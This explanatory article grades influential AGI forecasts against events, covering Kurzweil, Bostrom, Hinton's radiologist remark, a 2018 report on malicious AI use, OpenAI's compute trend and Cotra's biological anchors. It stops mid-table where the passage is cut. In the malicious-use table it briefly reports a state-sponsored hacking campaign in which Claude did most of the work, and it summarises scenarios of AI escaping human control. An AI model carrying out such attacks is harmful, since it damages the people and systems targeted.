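# How accurate have influential AGI forecasts and scenarios been?

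## What the documents are and how forecasts are graded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Since the 2010s, a small number of books, essays, models and company statements have shaped what researchers, investors and governments expect from AGI and when they expect it. Several also describe the years before AGI arrives, including how many chips companies will buy, what AI will be able to do in a given year, how much money it will earn and how governments will react.

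A scenario document is a public text that describes a future course of AI in enough detail for readers to check parts of it. The best known is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story about the years 2025 to 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group wrote that it had worked hard to make the story concrete and falsifiable, and that grading it now is one more way to forecast when AGI will come.

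Other influential forecasts take plainer forms. Some are models with a date as their output, some are remarks from a stage, and sceptics have published their own dated lists, such as Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard*, which the roboticist drew up in January 2018. The main documents are these:

| Document | Author | Date | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | 2014 | AI could pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, and people might not be able to control it |
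| Remark on radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists within five to ten years |
| Biological anchors model | Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | The computing done by brains indicates how much AI needs; median date around 2050 |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Daniel Kokotajlo | 2021 | A year-by-year story of bigger models, chatbots and AI propaganda |
| *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 | AGI by 2027 is plausible, with superintelligence soon after |
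| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and four co-authors | 2025 | AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027 |
| Company statements | Heads of AI companies | 2021–2026 | AGI, or something close to it, within a few years |
| Essays on slow progress | Rodney Brooks and others | from 2018 | AI will arrive and spread much later than enthusiasts expect |

### Vocabulary

Most of these forecasts start from computing power, or compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A training run is the calculation that turns data into a working model, and Kokotajlo's 2021 story put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and two OOMs are a factor of a hundred.

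Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. Effective compute is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a company uses ten times as much compute as it did two years ago, and better methods need only a third as much compute for the same performance, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. That is about 1.5 OOMs, with 1 from the hardware and roughly 0.5 from the methods.

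Ability is harder to measure. Recent forecasts rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would take. An AI with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the AI may need only minutes. Its horizon at 80% will be shorter.

The usual measure of revenue is annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company that took in $1 billion in December has annualised revenue of $12 billion, even if it took in only $6 billion that year.

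A forecast date may be a mode, which is the single most likely date, or a median, which has half the probability on each side. The mode is often earlier, since AGI can't arrive before today but could take many decades, and that long tail pulls the median later. Someone can consistently name 2027 as the most likely year and think that AGI will probably come after 2030. *AI 2027* has caused some confusion on this point. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog describes a widely shared chart that plots one author's mode next to another's median.

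### Ways of grading

The simplest method is to mark each claim true or false and report the share that came true. *2025 in AI predictions* roughly does this. For example, one social media user had expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, so the claim counted as false. This method is easy to follow, but it treats a miss by a month the same as a miss by a century, and a bold correct prediction the same as a safe one.

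Arb Research, a consultancy, built difficulty into the score when it graded three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, on the predictions in their non-fiction. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, describes the project, which he commissioned. Each prediction gets 0 for correctness if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was unambiguously right. The grader then multiplies that by a mark for difficulty:

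- 1: people generally knew it already
- 2: experts agreed on it
- 3: speculative, but on trend
- 4: above trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025) applied the same rubric to Kokotajlo's story. Under this rubric, a near miss at difficulty 5 earns 5 points, while a fully correct prediction of something experts already agreed about earns 4. Failed predictions all score zero, so a bold claim that fails is penalized no more than a timid one. The marks are judgement calls, and Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Separately, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model mark predictions from an Asimov article for correctness. The model gave the same mark as Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out.

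When forecasters state probabilities, graders can use the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

- 80% on an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 80% on an event that does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, scores ten of its author's forecasts for the year. The author had given an 80% chance that AI would still be unable, without special help, to play Pokémon or a similarly hard video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May 2026, over months of play, and in June another Anthropic model, Fable, finished a second in about 50 hours. That forecast scores 0.64. But a forecaster whose 80% claims come true 80% of the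 time will also score 0.64 on one claim in five, and will average 0.16, so it takes many forecasts to tell bad luck from bad judgement. Most scenario documents attach few probabilities to their claims, and Spicer thinks the Brier score is the wrong tool for such texts.

Any of these scores needs a baseline, meaning the prediction for the same question from other forecasters or from a simple rule such as "last year's growth continues". Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good hit rate, so he reads the predictions and judges how hard they look. Sometimes history provides a baseline. The French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, as John Rennie points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Yet admirers of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with foreseeing, in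 a 1990 book, that ordinary people would use networked computers for information and services.

### Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is the best test of how much a score depends on the grader, because several people have graded it. The book contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. They rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that the price and performance of information technology improve exponentially, and that when progress in one technology slows, another continues the trend.

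Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct" (86% together), 17 partially correct, and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was still a few years from coming true, because the book made its predictions by decade. Earlier that year, he had counted only 108 predictions in the book and rated 102 (94%) correct or essentially correct.

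Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted graders with no stake in the answer. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Eighteen signed up, and nine of them made a total of 531 assessments. Each worked through the statements in a separate random order, so that nobody could pick the easy or annoying ones. Armstrong's instructions gave Kurzweil a two-year grace period, to 2011, but no benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording. He told volunteers to judge whether somebody in 1999 could have profited from believing each statement, and not to mark a statement down for being trivial.

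In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, this time with 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned their sheets and 24 of those graded every statement, for a total of 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* carries the full distribution for that round. The percentages are shares of all assessments, with rounding:

| Assessment | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
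|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil's self-assessed 86% falls to 42% if "weakly true" counts as correct, and to 27% if it doesn't. A parallel group of volunteers from the site Youtopia, who chose which statements to grade, was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong thought 42% was respectable for ten-year predictions, many of them quite specific, but he faulted Kurzweil's self-assessment. The twenty-year predictions did far worse, with two thirds of assessments grading them false or weakly false.

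Armstrong's numbers deserve more weight than Kurzweil's because Armstrong fixed the rules beforehand and randomised the order. But they are still the opinions of a few dozen people from one online community. A commenter on the 2013 results also noted that a volunteer who has never heard of a new product will wrongly mark a prediction of it as false.

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes data-heavy essays, graded more strictly. In 2022 Luu graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid hand-picking the sample, and scored their claims as written. Kurzweil got 7%, but the predictions came from a list on Wikipedia, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Armstrong's. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Patrick Dixon, a business futurist, scored highest, at 10%, and Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, was mostly too vague to score. Luu thinks they did poorly because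 they applied one or two big ideas, typically exponential growth, to fields they understood only superficially, and never reviewed their failures.

For contrast, Luu added some people with better records, but chose them from memory and admits this could bias the comparison. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored about 4.5 out of 9 on predictions about his own industry. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets, largely by waiting for other people to say something rash and then betting against it. Caplan's record is excellent but contains almost no information about what big changes are coming, which is a good reason not to rank forecasters by hit rate alone.

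Karnofsky looked at Armstrong's two rounds and placed Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu also objected to this, arguing from the same data that it was rounding up, because a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written.

### Why the scores differ

Much of the gap comes from vague wording. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and the environment. This was not a good forecast on any reading. It was wrong if taken literally, and if it meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, IEEE Spectrum observed that it was already true when he said it, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. Brooks avoids this problem by attaching "No Earlier Than" or "By" and a date to his claims, as the *Predictions Scorecard* explains.

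Vagueness is a bigger problem when authors grade their own forecasts, because they remember what they meant. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. Authors don't always grade themselves generously (Yegge thought Luu's marks for him were too high), but someone else should still check their marks.

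Related predictions are also graded separately, even when they rest on the same idea. In the 2019 round, all the graders agreed that five statements were flatly false, and all five concerned convincing virtual reality or three-dimensional projection, so Kurzweil lost five points for one mistaken expectation. Similarly, a forecaster who correctly expects chips to keep improving can get one hit by predicting that directly, or several by making separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software.

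Easy claims can inflate a score in a similar way. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who commented on the 2013 results had marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives a score of 50% even though the forecast of intelligent roads failed.

Stories are hard to grade because they need details whether or not the author believes in them. Kokotajlo's story needed a winner for the 2024 American election, and it mentions "Harris' election". A grader could count that as a failed prediction, but Spicer notes that Kokotajlo offered the story as one way things might go. Even when an author is confident in each detail, some will probably be wrong. If ten independent details are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. But a forecaster can also use the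 story format as an excuse. In a dialogue in Kurzweil's book, a character from the future reports that new drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and Kurzweil answers that he hadn't been willing to predict that. IEEE Spectrum called this having it both ways, which seems fair. A sensible grader puts most weight on the trends and turning points that a story depends on, and little on names and incidental events.

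### Verdicts and kinds of claim

Grading a forecast only as true or false also hides whether the forecaster was wrong about what would happen or only about when. In 2020 a commenter on Armstrong's results noted that several of Kurzweil's software predictions for 2019, such as usable speech transcription and machine translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. Carbon nanotube computer chips, which he had also predicted for 2019, were still not close. The difference matters for planning, since a business built around translation would only have been early, while one built around nanotube chips would have failed.

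Six verdicts keep such cases apart:

- Right: it happened, at about the time forecast.
- Too fast: the forecast put it sooner than it happened. For a quantity that is still rising, such as revenue, reality is behind the forecast figure but moving towards it.
- Too slow: it happened sooner than forecast.
- Wrong: it didn't happen and isn't on its way, or something contrary happened.
- Not yet due: the date lies after December 2026 and events haven't settled the matter.
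- Too vague to grade: reasonable readers could call it a hit or a miss on the same facts.

For a scenario with many dated steps, graders can also measure how much too fast it was with the pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. The AI Futures Project estimated a multiplier of roughly 0.65 for *AI 2027*'s quantitative predictions for 2025.

The claims fall into four kinds: compute (chips, training runs, spending and electric power), capability (what AI can do), economy (revenue, use and jobs) and politics (governments, security, China and public opinion). An overall percentage can hide large differences in accuracy between them. Spicer had the sense that the specific technical claims in Kokotajlo's story held up better than its claims about the effects on society.

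## Forecasts of the 2010s: Superintelligence, radiologists and the growth of computing

The influential AI texts of the 2010s contain far fewer claims with dates attached than Kurzweil's lists. The most famous of them, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), mostly argues about what would happen if people built machines much more intelligent than themselves, and it forecasts very little. Most of its claims that can now be checked are in the first chapter, where Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, reviews what AI could do at the time and when experts expected it to match people.

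### Go and the date of AGI

By the time of the book, programs had beaten the best humans at checkers, backgammon and chess, but not at Go, a board game with vastly more possible positions than chess. In 2012 the best Go programs reached 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur, and they had been gaining about one dan (a step in the game's ranking system) per year. If that continued, Bostrom wrote in the chapter's table of games, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". That means 2022 counting from his data, or 2024 counting from the book's publication.

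AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2017. The date implied by Bostrom's remark was therefore between five and eight years too late.

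Many experts' guesses were slightly further off than Bostrom's. In Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (January 2016), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna recalled that many experts had not expected AI to master Go within the next decade. Bostrom had extrapolated from the progress of programs that chose moves by simulating large numbers of games and counting the wins. AlphaGo kept the search but added neural networks, which learned first from the games of human experts and then from self-play. Extrapolating from the older programs could not have accounted for that addition.

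For AGI, Bostrom mostly reported surveys of AI researchers. Their combined median estimate was a 50% chance that AI would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2040. He thought the surveys put too little weight on late dates, since they left only a 10% chance of arrival after 2075. He also expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI sooner than the respondents did. It is too early to judge these forecasts. AI had not reached human level by 2022, but the respondents had given it only a 10% chance of doing so.

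One claim in the chapter is too vague to grade, though it looks testable. Bostrom discussed the common view that understanding language is as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. He wrote that anyone whose AI understood language as well as an adult would probably either have general AI already or be "but a very short step" from it. By 2023 chatbots could discuss most subjects about as fluently as an educated adult, but they still couldn't do most people's jobs. A critic could call the claim wrong on that evidence, while a defender could answer that the chatbots didn't fully understand what they read, or that a few years is a very short step.

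### Tim Urban's “The AI Revolution”

Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, brought the ideas of Bostrom and Kurzweil to a much larger audience in January 2015 with a two-part essay. Most of the essay is impossible to grade. For example, the second part, *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), describes Bostrom's picture of every species wobbling along a balance beam until it falls off into either extinction or immortality. The picture has no date, so nothing that happened by 2026 could count for or against it.

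Most of the dates Urban gave came from other people. The 2040 median for AGI is the survey figure from Bostrom's book. Urban added a transition of about 20 years to reach superintelligence around 2060, as a reader's highlights on tophsnotes show. He took from Kurzweil the idea that the world had made a whole 20th century's worth of progress between 2000 and 2014, and would do so again by 2021. That prediction has a deadline, but there is no unit for measuring a century's worth of progress.

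The essay does make one forecast that can be tested well, about how much computing $1,000 buys. Urban used Kurzweil's estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. According to *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025), a summary of the essay, $1,000 bought about a trillionth of a brain's computing power in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015. Another thousandfold increase would bring it to a whole brain's computing power by 2025.

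Hardware at that price did not reach Urban's estimate for the human brain in time. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale at $999 in January 2025, does about 56 trillion operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, or roughly 1/180 of his estimate. Nvidia advertises about 1.8 quadrillion in the much coarser arithmetic that AI programs can use, which is still less than a fifth. Urban's claim was only about hardware, and he was clear that cheap hardware would not be intelligent by itself.

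### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made his best-known forecast at a machine learning conference in 2016, where he said "People should stop training radiologists now." In a longer excerpt quoted by the podcast Data Skeptic, he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them in five years, then added "it might be ten years". His reason, quoted in the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, was that a machine "can get a lot more experience" than a doctor. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two other prominent AI researchers on stage, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, didn't push back. Gans found the argument compelling too.

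Hinton was making a claim about capability and drawing a conclusion about jobs, and the two have fared differently.

AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which reported first results from 80,000 women in 2023, radiologists using AI found at least as many cancers as the usual pairs of readers, with 44% less reading. But most radiology models are built for one task on one type of image, such as detecting lung nodules on chest scans. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Many conditions also have too few well-labelled images to train a reliable model. In 2021 deep learning was better than radiologists at detecting some findings but nowhere near replacing their reading as a whole, and that was still broadly true in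 2025. It is fair to call Hinton's forecast too fast, even with the ten years he allowed.

The conclusion about jobs was wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) cites a count by the Neiman Institute, a health policy group, showing that the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. In 2025, according to Gans, American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, while consumer prices rose by about 36%. The Ledger marks Hinton's whole forecast as missed because headcount grew. Headcount is a good test of the advice to stop training people, but a strange test of whether deep learning reads scans better.

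Better AI image reading didn't lead to fewer radiologists, mainly because diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. They also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and decide which images to take. If AI halved the time spent on diagnosis, it would free a sixth of the working week, and a 20% rise in workload would fill it again. Even an AI that did all the diagnosis would only offset a 50% rise. Rules and liability also slowed adoption. In the US, a company that retrains an approved model needs fresh approval, and insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one flaw could harm many patients.

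AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton later told the New York Times he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defense of his claim about AI's capabilities, but not of his advice, which depended on image analysis being most of a radiologist's job.

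The advice wasn't absurd, though, because doctors take so long to train. In The New Republic, a radiology trainee recalls being a third-year college student when Hinton spoke in 2016, and was still in the second year of residency in 2024. If AI had been going to take over the work by 2026, that would have been a sensible time to warn the student. But a hospital system that had followed the advice would now face a much worse shortage of radiologists.

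Gans and his co-authors did better in their book *Prediction Machines* by looking up what radiologists do. They listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overriding the machine. Gans now argues that the profession's good health should reassure other workers. This seems too strong, because radiologists have survived software that does only part of one of their tasks, which is weak evidence about AI that could do the other tasks too.

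### Malicious uses of AI

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, which means until about February 2023. The 26 authors came mostly from universities, think tanks and AI labs. They wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and that some might never happen. That makes strict grading unfair, but it is still worth asking which misuses arrived and when:

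| Misuse described in 2018 | Early clear case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a real person's voice | March 2019: fraudsters copy a chief executive's voice and take €220,000 from a British energy firm | Right |
| Fake accounts that pass for real people | December 2019: Facebook removes a political network that used AI-generated profile photos | Right |
| Fabricated video of a national leader | March 2022: a fake video shows Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender | Right |
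| Impersonation on a video call | Early 2024: an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong pays out about $25 million after a call with fake colleagues | Too fast, by a year |
| AI that carries out hacking | September 2025: Anthropic detects a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which its model Claude did most of the work | Too fast |
| Terrorist attack by an autonomous robot | None publicly known by 2023 | Too fast |

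The deceptions described in the scenarios happened on time, but the more physical or technical attacks didn't. In the scenario for physical attacks, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister after the robot recognises her face. Terrorists were already using drones in 2018, but people flew them. In one of the hacking scenarios, criminals find new software flaws with neural networks, infect hundreds of millions of devices and demand €300 each from tens of millions of people. Nothing on that scale had happened by 2023.

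Part of the reason is that convincing fakes were nearly possible when the report was written. Face-swapped videos had started spreading on Reddit in late 2017, and companies were already selling voice imitation. A fraudster also needs to fool only one person once, while a hacking program has to get many steps right in a row. Brundage and colleagues partly expected this. They thought people would be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from cyberattacks, and they qualified the idea of AI out-hacking humans with "perhaps not for some time".

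Some of the correct predictions deserve little credit. One was that governments would use automated surveillance to suppress dissent, but police in China's Xinjiang region were already using a data platform to flag people for investigation. That prediction rates a 1, the lowest level, on the difficulty scale Arb Research used for science-fiction writers' predictions.

Brundage and colleagues thought that developers and regulators would increasingly limit access to powerful AI, a less noticed expectation that proved fairly accurate. A year later, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of malicious use, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits were partial, since other developers kept releasing models openly, but Brundage and colleagues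 had also doubted that anyone could fully stop code from spreading.

The 2018 report is a better forecast than the security industry survey it cites. In that survey, taken at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case when they published, and the voice fraud came a year later.

### OpenAI's compute trend

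Three months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. The first was AlexNet, an image-recognition network that trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. The largest was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned entirely from playing itself. It used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. Along the line of best fit, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise over the same period.

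OpenAI hedged on the future, but not by much. It called it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", and thought that with enough economic incentive the trend could last several more years. Five more years gives:

- Doubling every 3.4 months: 60 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 17.6 doublings, and 2^17.6 ≈ 200,000
- Fourfold growth a year: 4⁵ ≈ 1,000
- Fivefold growth a year: 5⁵ ≈ 3,100

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the training compute used for leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. From 2012 to 2022, the estimated doubling time was 5.7 months, equivalent to growth by a factor of about 4.3 each year.

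The gap is clearer in individual models. Continuing the OpenAI trend for five years from AlphaGo Zero gives about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2022. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 1,500 times less. GPT-4 used only about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, well short even of fourfold annual growth, because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend for its time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero nearly eight years earlier.

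The slowdown began almost as soon as OpenAI published the trend. The online note *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings.

The main reason was money. Chips improved after 2012, but most of the growth came from researchers using more of them. In OpenAI's account, each result used one to eight graphics processors in 2012–2014, 10 to 100 in 2014–2016, and much larger systems after that. A company that started with two gaming cards could multiply its hardware a thousandfold and still spend only a few million dollars, but it could do so only once.

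OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. If it cost $5 million, hardware for 200,000 times as much computing would have cost $1 trillion at the same prices, which was OpenAI's figure for the world's annual spending on computer hardware. Even if chips gave twice as much computing per dollar every two years, the hardware for a single training run of that size in 2023 would have cost nearly $180 billion, more than any AI company could have paid.

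OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, but didn't estimate how soon. Within two months, Carey (2018) concluded in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that it could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years before experiments became unaffordable. The trend didn't last even that long. Still, OpenAI was right that training compute would keep growing much faster than Moore's law. Planning for fivefold growth would have been far better preparation than planning for a doubling every two years.

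### Verdicts by kind of claim

| Kind | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | OpenAI: the largest training runs could keep doubling every 3.4 months for several years | Too fast |
| Compute | OpenAI: training compute will keep outpacing Moore's law | Right |
| Compute | Urban: $1,000 buys as much computing as a brain by 2025 | Too fast |
| Capability | Bostrom: Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade | Too slow |
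| Capability | Bostrom: human-level AI has a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and superintelligence may follow fairly soon | Not yet due |
| Capability | Bostrom: AI that understands language like an adult is at most a short step from general AI | Too vague to grade |
| Capability | Urban, after Kurzweil: another 20th century's worth of progress by 2021 | Too vague to grade |
| Capability | Hinton: deep learning does better than radiologists within five years, perhaps ten | Too fast |
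| Economy | Hinton: people should stop training radiologists | Wrong |
| Politics | Brundage and colleagues: voice fraud, fake accounts and fabricated video by 2023 | Right |
| Politics | Brundage and colleagues: AI-run hacking and attacks by autonomous robots by 2023 | Too fast |
| Politics | Brundage and colleagues: developers and regulators increasingly limit access to powerful AI | Right |

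## The biological anchors model of 2020 and its one bad parameter

OpenAI's 2018 trend line showed how fast training compute was growing, but turning it into a date for AGI required knowing how much compute AGI would need. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), using the human brain, a human childhood and the evolution of animals as reference points, or anchors. Her draft became the usual starting point for arguments about AGI dates in the early 2020s. Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject.

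Cotra used "transformative AI" (TAI) to mean software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She defined it by its effect on the economy rather than its abilities, but most readers have treated her dates for TAI as dates for AGI.

### From brains to a date

Cotra estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She thought the AI designs of 2020 were less efficient than brains, so she allowed ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP, for each second of human-level thinking. A neural network running at that rate would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers that change during training), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

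Larger networks need more training examples, and each example takes some thinking. Her formula multiplies three terms:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds of thinking per example × number of examples

The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. It reflects how long it takes to get feedback on a model's performance, which is almost immediate when the model is learning to predict the next word but might take years when it is learning to run a company. A horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times as much compute. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she did the calculation for short, medium and long horizons.

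She then added three anchors that use other biological quantities:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does from birth to adulthood, plus a wide margin | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds or minutes per example | 10³¹ |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 3 × 10³³ |
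| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, hours or days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, months or years per example | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All the computing in all animal brains since neurons first appeared | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the six anchors. She reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. She also trimmed the bottom of the range because the lifetime anchor gave a substantial chance to amounts of compute that developers had already used. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes this problem.

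The other half of the model estimates how much compute a developer can afford. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a fixed limit.

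With 3% economic growth, the spending ceiling in 2050 is about $500 billion, and a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for a total of 2 × 10³² FLOP. That is enough for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors as they stand, and for the genome and medium-horizon anchors after 30 years of algorithmic progress, but far too little for the other two. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the model's resulting probability of transformative AI as 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median was also about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

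### The forecasts that held up

Cotra's figures for 2025 imply that the largest training run would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP ($1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar), more than a thousand times the compute used for GPT-3. Grok 4, from the same year, used about 5 × 10²⁶. This is a remarkably good five-year forecast, though it involved some luck because her errors on spending and price partly offset each other. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost only about $400 million, and by 2023 a dollar already bought more computing than Cotra had expected for 2025.

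The best baseline comes from a 2022 tournament in which 31 or 32 "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions, answered each of three questions closely related to Cotra's inputs. Their median estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Hadshar found that a real training run had already passed that by 2023. Putting their figures for spending, price and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model moves its median forecast to about 2090. They did better than her on one input, expecting the compute needed for a fixed image task to halve every 1.6 years.

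Cotra also thought that models trained on short tasks could speed up or automate more than 5% of valuable human work, in areas such as customer service, routine coding and research assistance. She described how a company might train a customer service model on internet text, fine-tune it on good examples, then improve it using people's ratings. OpenAI built ChatGPT in much the same way two years later. Nobody has measured the 5% well, but she was right about which kinds of work language models would be useful for.

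### Davidson's extension and Crox's report card

In Cotra's model, AI either is transformative or isn't. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced that threshold with a gradual rise in the share of work AI can do. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In the abstract of his report for Open Philanthropy, his best guess is that AGI requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value. As that share rises, AI attracts more investment and does more of the research itself, so progress accelerates. Going from 20% to 100% takes about three years, according to blogger Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. These feedbacks moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

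By 2025, forecasters could compare the inputs with what had happened. John Crox did so for Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), using Epoch AI's data. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, applied the comparison to Cotra as well. The figures below are yearly multiples, so 3.0 means a tripling every year:

| Input | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
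| Willingness to spend on training | Fairly close, in Alexander's view | About 2.5 |
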